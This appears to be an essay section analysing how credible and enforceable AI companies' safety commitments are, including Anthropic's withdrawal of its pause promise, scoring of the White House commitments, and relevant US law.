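Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis does best by keeping her word, because she gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits. But if Artemis secretly planned to hunt rabbits, she would still want Calliope to believe her, because she would get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and only 7 if Calliope hunted rabbits too.

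A laboratory that wants a joint pause in AI development will say it would stop if the others did, and so will one that plans to keep training while its rivals stop. As long as nobody can verify a joint pause, both will keep working, and an observer cannot tell which is sincere.

Farrell and Rabin nevertheless suspect that talking would help the hunters cooperate. They make a similar point about two competing firms, where one tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Antitrust law discourages competitors from talking this way about prices, and experiments suggest that this is justified.

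Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains several promises that depend on competitors. In one, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether such conditions apply. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise to delay may never apply.

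Schelling's partial solution is to divide a large promise into small ones. Two laboratories could start with a two-week pause, confirmed by evaluators inside both. Neither would lose much if the other cheated, and each would have some evidence of the other's compliance before risking a longer pause.

### Scoring promises against conduct

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether outside experts test a company's models. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

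The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Meta 67% and Apple 13%. xAI had not signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. This does not show that membership improved conduct, because the Forum's members include the largest developers, which had more to publish.

Several scores related to outside oversight were lower. Half of the companies had published enough evidence of outside red-teaming to get credit for it, but Microsoft had not. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, based on their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The average score for protecting model weights is 17% in one part of the paper and 23% in another, because Palantir is listed with a score of zero in one place and full marks in the other.

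A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so a company that did the work without disclosing it would also get a zero. High scores can also mislead, because many of the fourteen companies that got the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images got it for having no models that produce them. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether a company did something because of its promise or would have done it anyway. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies report publicly on each one.

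For the Seoul commitments, METR's count of published safety policies shows which companies wrote one but doesn't measure whether they follow it. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index also judged the policies' content. But outsiders can't tell from reading a policy whether a company would stop work on a profitable model when the policy required it.

These studies also leave out the companies' recommendations to governments, such as OpenAI's call for an international authority and Microsoft's plan for licenses.

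### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained potentially one of the most expensive promises any AI company had made. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

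The policy did affect Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, mainly against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It had developed better filters for dangerous content in order to comply with its own rules.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omitted the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that the capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. The second reason was that politics had turned against regulation. The third was that one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards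 that later levels would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community.

Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it referred to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

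The argument about less careful rivals is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and made the promise anyway. That promise did not depend on every other company making it too, and one that does is much weaker. Anthropic had hoped other companies would copy its policy and governments would act by the time the hardest requirements took effect. Several companies did adopt similar policies, and some governments began to require them, but no government required a pause.

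The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what the company recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining why the benefits of its models justify the risks, but it has no rule that would stop the company's work. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must approve the report. The policy is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds.

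Some of the additions are useful. Anthropic gives the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, and roughly once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It must also get a public outside review of any heavily redacted report on a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. One sign that a model has crossed it is that the pace of progress has doubled, largely because of AI. METR's November estimate, about twice the earlier pace, was close to that.

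According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed that it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Formally, Anthropic did what its policy allowed, since the policy had always been open to revision. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was the ninth version in less than three years and the fifth that year.

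Anthropic could release itself from its promise, whereas Schelling's buyer had to worry that someone else would cancel his bet. Investors did not punish Anthropic much when it did so, and by early June it had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory. If a company loses so little by breaking a public promise, the promise does not constrain it much.

OpenAI had already added a similar escape clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The revised policy said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment publicly.

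### What a court could enforce

Schelling observed that the "right" to be sued gives a company the power to make promises, because nobody would lend money to a company that no court could force to repay. Most statements about AI oversight lack this legal backing.

Suppose a company promises on its website to give outside evaluators 30 days with every new model before release. It gives them three days, then tells the public it kept its promise. American law might apply to this conduct in four main ways.

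The public has no contract with the company. The evaluator may have one, and if it guaranteed 30 days, the evaluator could sue if the company gave it fewer. But the evaluator could also agree to accept three days, and nobody outside the contract could object. METR's contract with Anthropic has the same limitation, since the two could agree to change its terms.

If a company makes a promise in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, it must keep that promise, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The company can avoid a penalty by changing the framework and publishing its reasons before it breaks the promise, or by keeping its most ambitious promises out of the framework. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53 also prohibits materially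 false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which could cover false claims about a voluntary policy.

Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against claims likely to mislead customers about something that matters to their choices. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating an earlier privacy settlement. A false claim about a 30-day test could also be deceptive, but the commission would have to show that the claim mattered to customers.

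Under securities law, investors can sue over a false statement that was important to the value of their shares. For an ordinary public statement, they usually have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. Courts tend to dismiss boasts such as "we take safety seriously" as too general to mislead anyone.

In this example, the company's main legal problem is that it falsely claimed to have kept its word. If it had announced beforehand that 30 days was no longer practical, most of the cases against it would be weak. American law is much better at punishing a company for lying about its safety promises than at making it keep them.

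### What changes when a company sells shares

A company that offers shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its business and the main risks to investors. Under American law, buyers can sue the company over an important falsehood or omission in its offering documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic took on this liability when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

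Before the sale, the website The State of AI argued that "candor that has been free is about to acquire a price". If Anthropic described the dangers of AI as its own staff do, hostile lawyers and senators could quote the document against it. If it played them down, investors could later point to what its staff had said. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. The article then offered mock risk factors, beginning with the collapse of civilization.

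Amodei's essays are meant to persuade voters and politicians that AI is dangerous enough to need new laws, and exaggerating the danger in them would bring little legal risk. The prospectus is written for investors. Exaggeration there could lower the share price and understatement could bring a lawsuit, so its claims about danger should deserve more trust, except that lawyers protect their clients by listing every risk they can think of. A sincere company and an insincere one would both warn that AI might cause a catastrophe, so the warning is about as informative as the free statement in the invented example. A prospectus is better evidence of sincerity when it states how much revenue the company is prepared to lose for safety.

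Selling shares makes some voluntary documents more important. A risk report that deceived investors about something material could now lead to a lawsuit, although no securities law required Anthropic to adopt the policy behind it. A company that warns investors that safety work may delay products can also delay them more easily, because shareholders cannot easily complain about a risk they knowingly accepted. This liability protects shareholders, so someone who feared a dangerous model but owned no shares could not use it to stop the release.

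### The main statements rated

The table rates each statement's cost by what the company gave up when making it, and its enforceability by whether an outsider could compel the company to comply.

| Statement | Cost | Specificity | Enforceability | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's call for an authority like the IAEA, 2023 | None | Medium: listed powers, but no threshold or date | None | Absent from its 2025 proposals; returned in vaguer form in 2026 |
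| Microsoft's plan for licenses, 2023 | None until a law passed | High, apart from the threshold | None | Brad Smith warned against preapproval in 2025 |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Low | Medium | None directly | Average disclosure score of 53% |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Low at first, potentially very high | Medium: later levels undefined | None | Led to stronger safeguards in 2025; withdrawn in 2026 |
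| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Low | Medium: companies set their own thresholds | None directly; some state laws now require similar policies | Twelve of twenty signatories had published policies by December 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Medium | Medium: no minimum testing time | None | Two joint tests with published results |
| xAI's signature of the EU Code's safety chapter, 2025 | Medium | High | Fines under the AI Act | Too early to judge; xAI was late with its Seoul policy |
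| OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit law, 2026 | Medium: OpenAI will need audits | High | State fines | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Anthropic's offer to slow down if others do, 2026 | None until others act | Low | None | Condition never met; a six-week delay of its own |
| Google DeepMind's plan for a standards body, 2026 | Low | Medium: no date for compulsory tests | None | Not launched by early December |
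| Meta's offer of partly trained models to the government, 2026 | Low until it hands them over | Low | None | Too early to judge |
| METR's access at Anthropic, 2026 | High | High | Contract, which the two can change | Critical findings published; much evidence redacted |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Low | Low | None | Too early to judge |

Microsoft's plan for licenses was among the most specific of these statements, but Microsoft gave up nothing by proposing it and did not stick with it. Detail makes it easier to see that a company has changed its mind, but does not increase what the company loses by doing so.

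### How far to believe them

Several companies have given something up when no law required it. OpenAI held back a model and postponed its share sale, and Anthropic gave METR access shortly before selling its own shares. Anthropic also kept asking for a binding rule in 2025, when that was unpopular in Washington, and later spent money supporting candidates who favored safeguards.

Even the way Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause is some evidence of sincerity. It could have kept the promise in name while defining the higher safety levels so loosely that its models would always comply. Anthropic says it rejected that option because doing so would undermine the policy's purpose. The open change brought criticism that a quieter one might have avoided.

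The timing is the best reason to doubt these commitments. OpenAI and Microsoft had both turned against licensing by May 2025, before any law required it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause as its models approached the levels at which it might have had to. Each company had an explanation, and Anthropic's was better than most. But all three retreated before their positions became burdensome, as a skeptic might have predicted in 2023.

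The sacrifices so far have also been fairly small. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will hardly postpone dangerous capabilities. The delay did not hurt the company's share price. A reputation for safety helps to sell AI to cautious businesses, so even a company interested only in sales might have given METR access.

It is harder to explain why such a company would have let METR publish its critical October review, which Anthropic had the right to block. Allowing publication is better evidence of Anthropic's candor than its essays, but it does not show that the company would stop work on a model that competitors were about to match.
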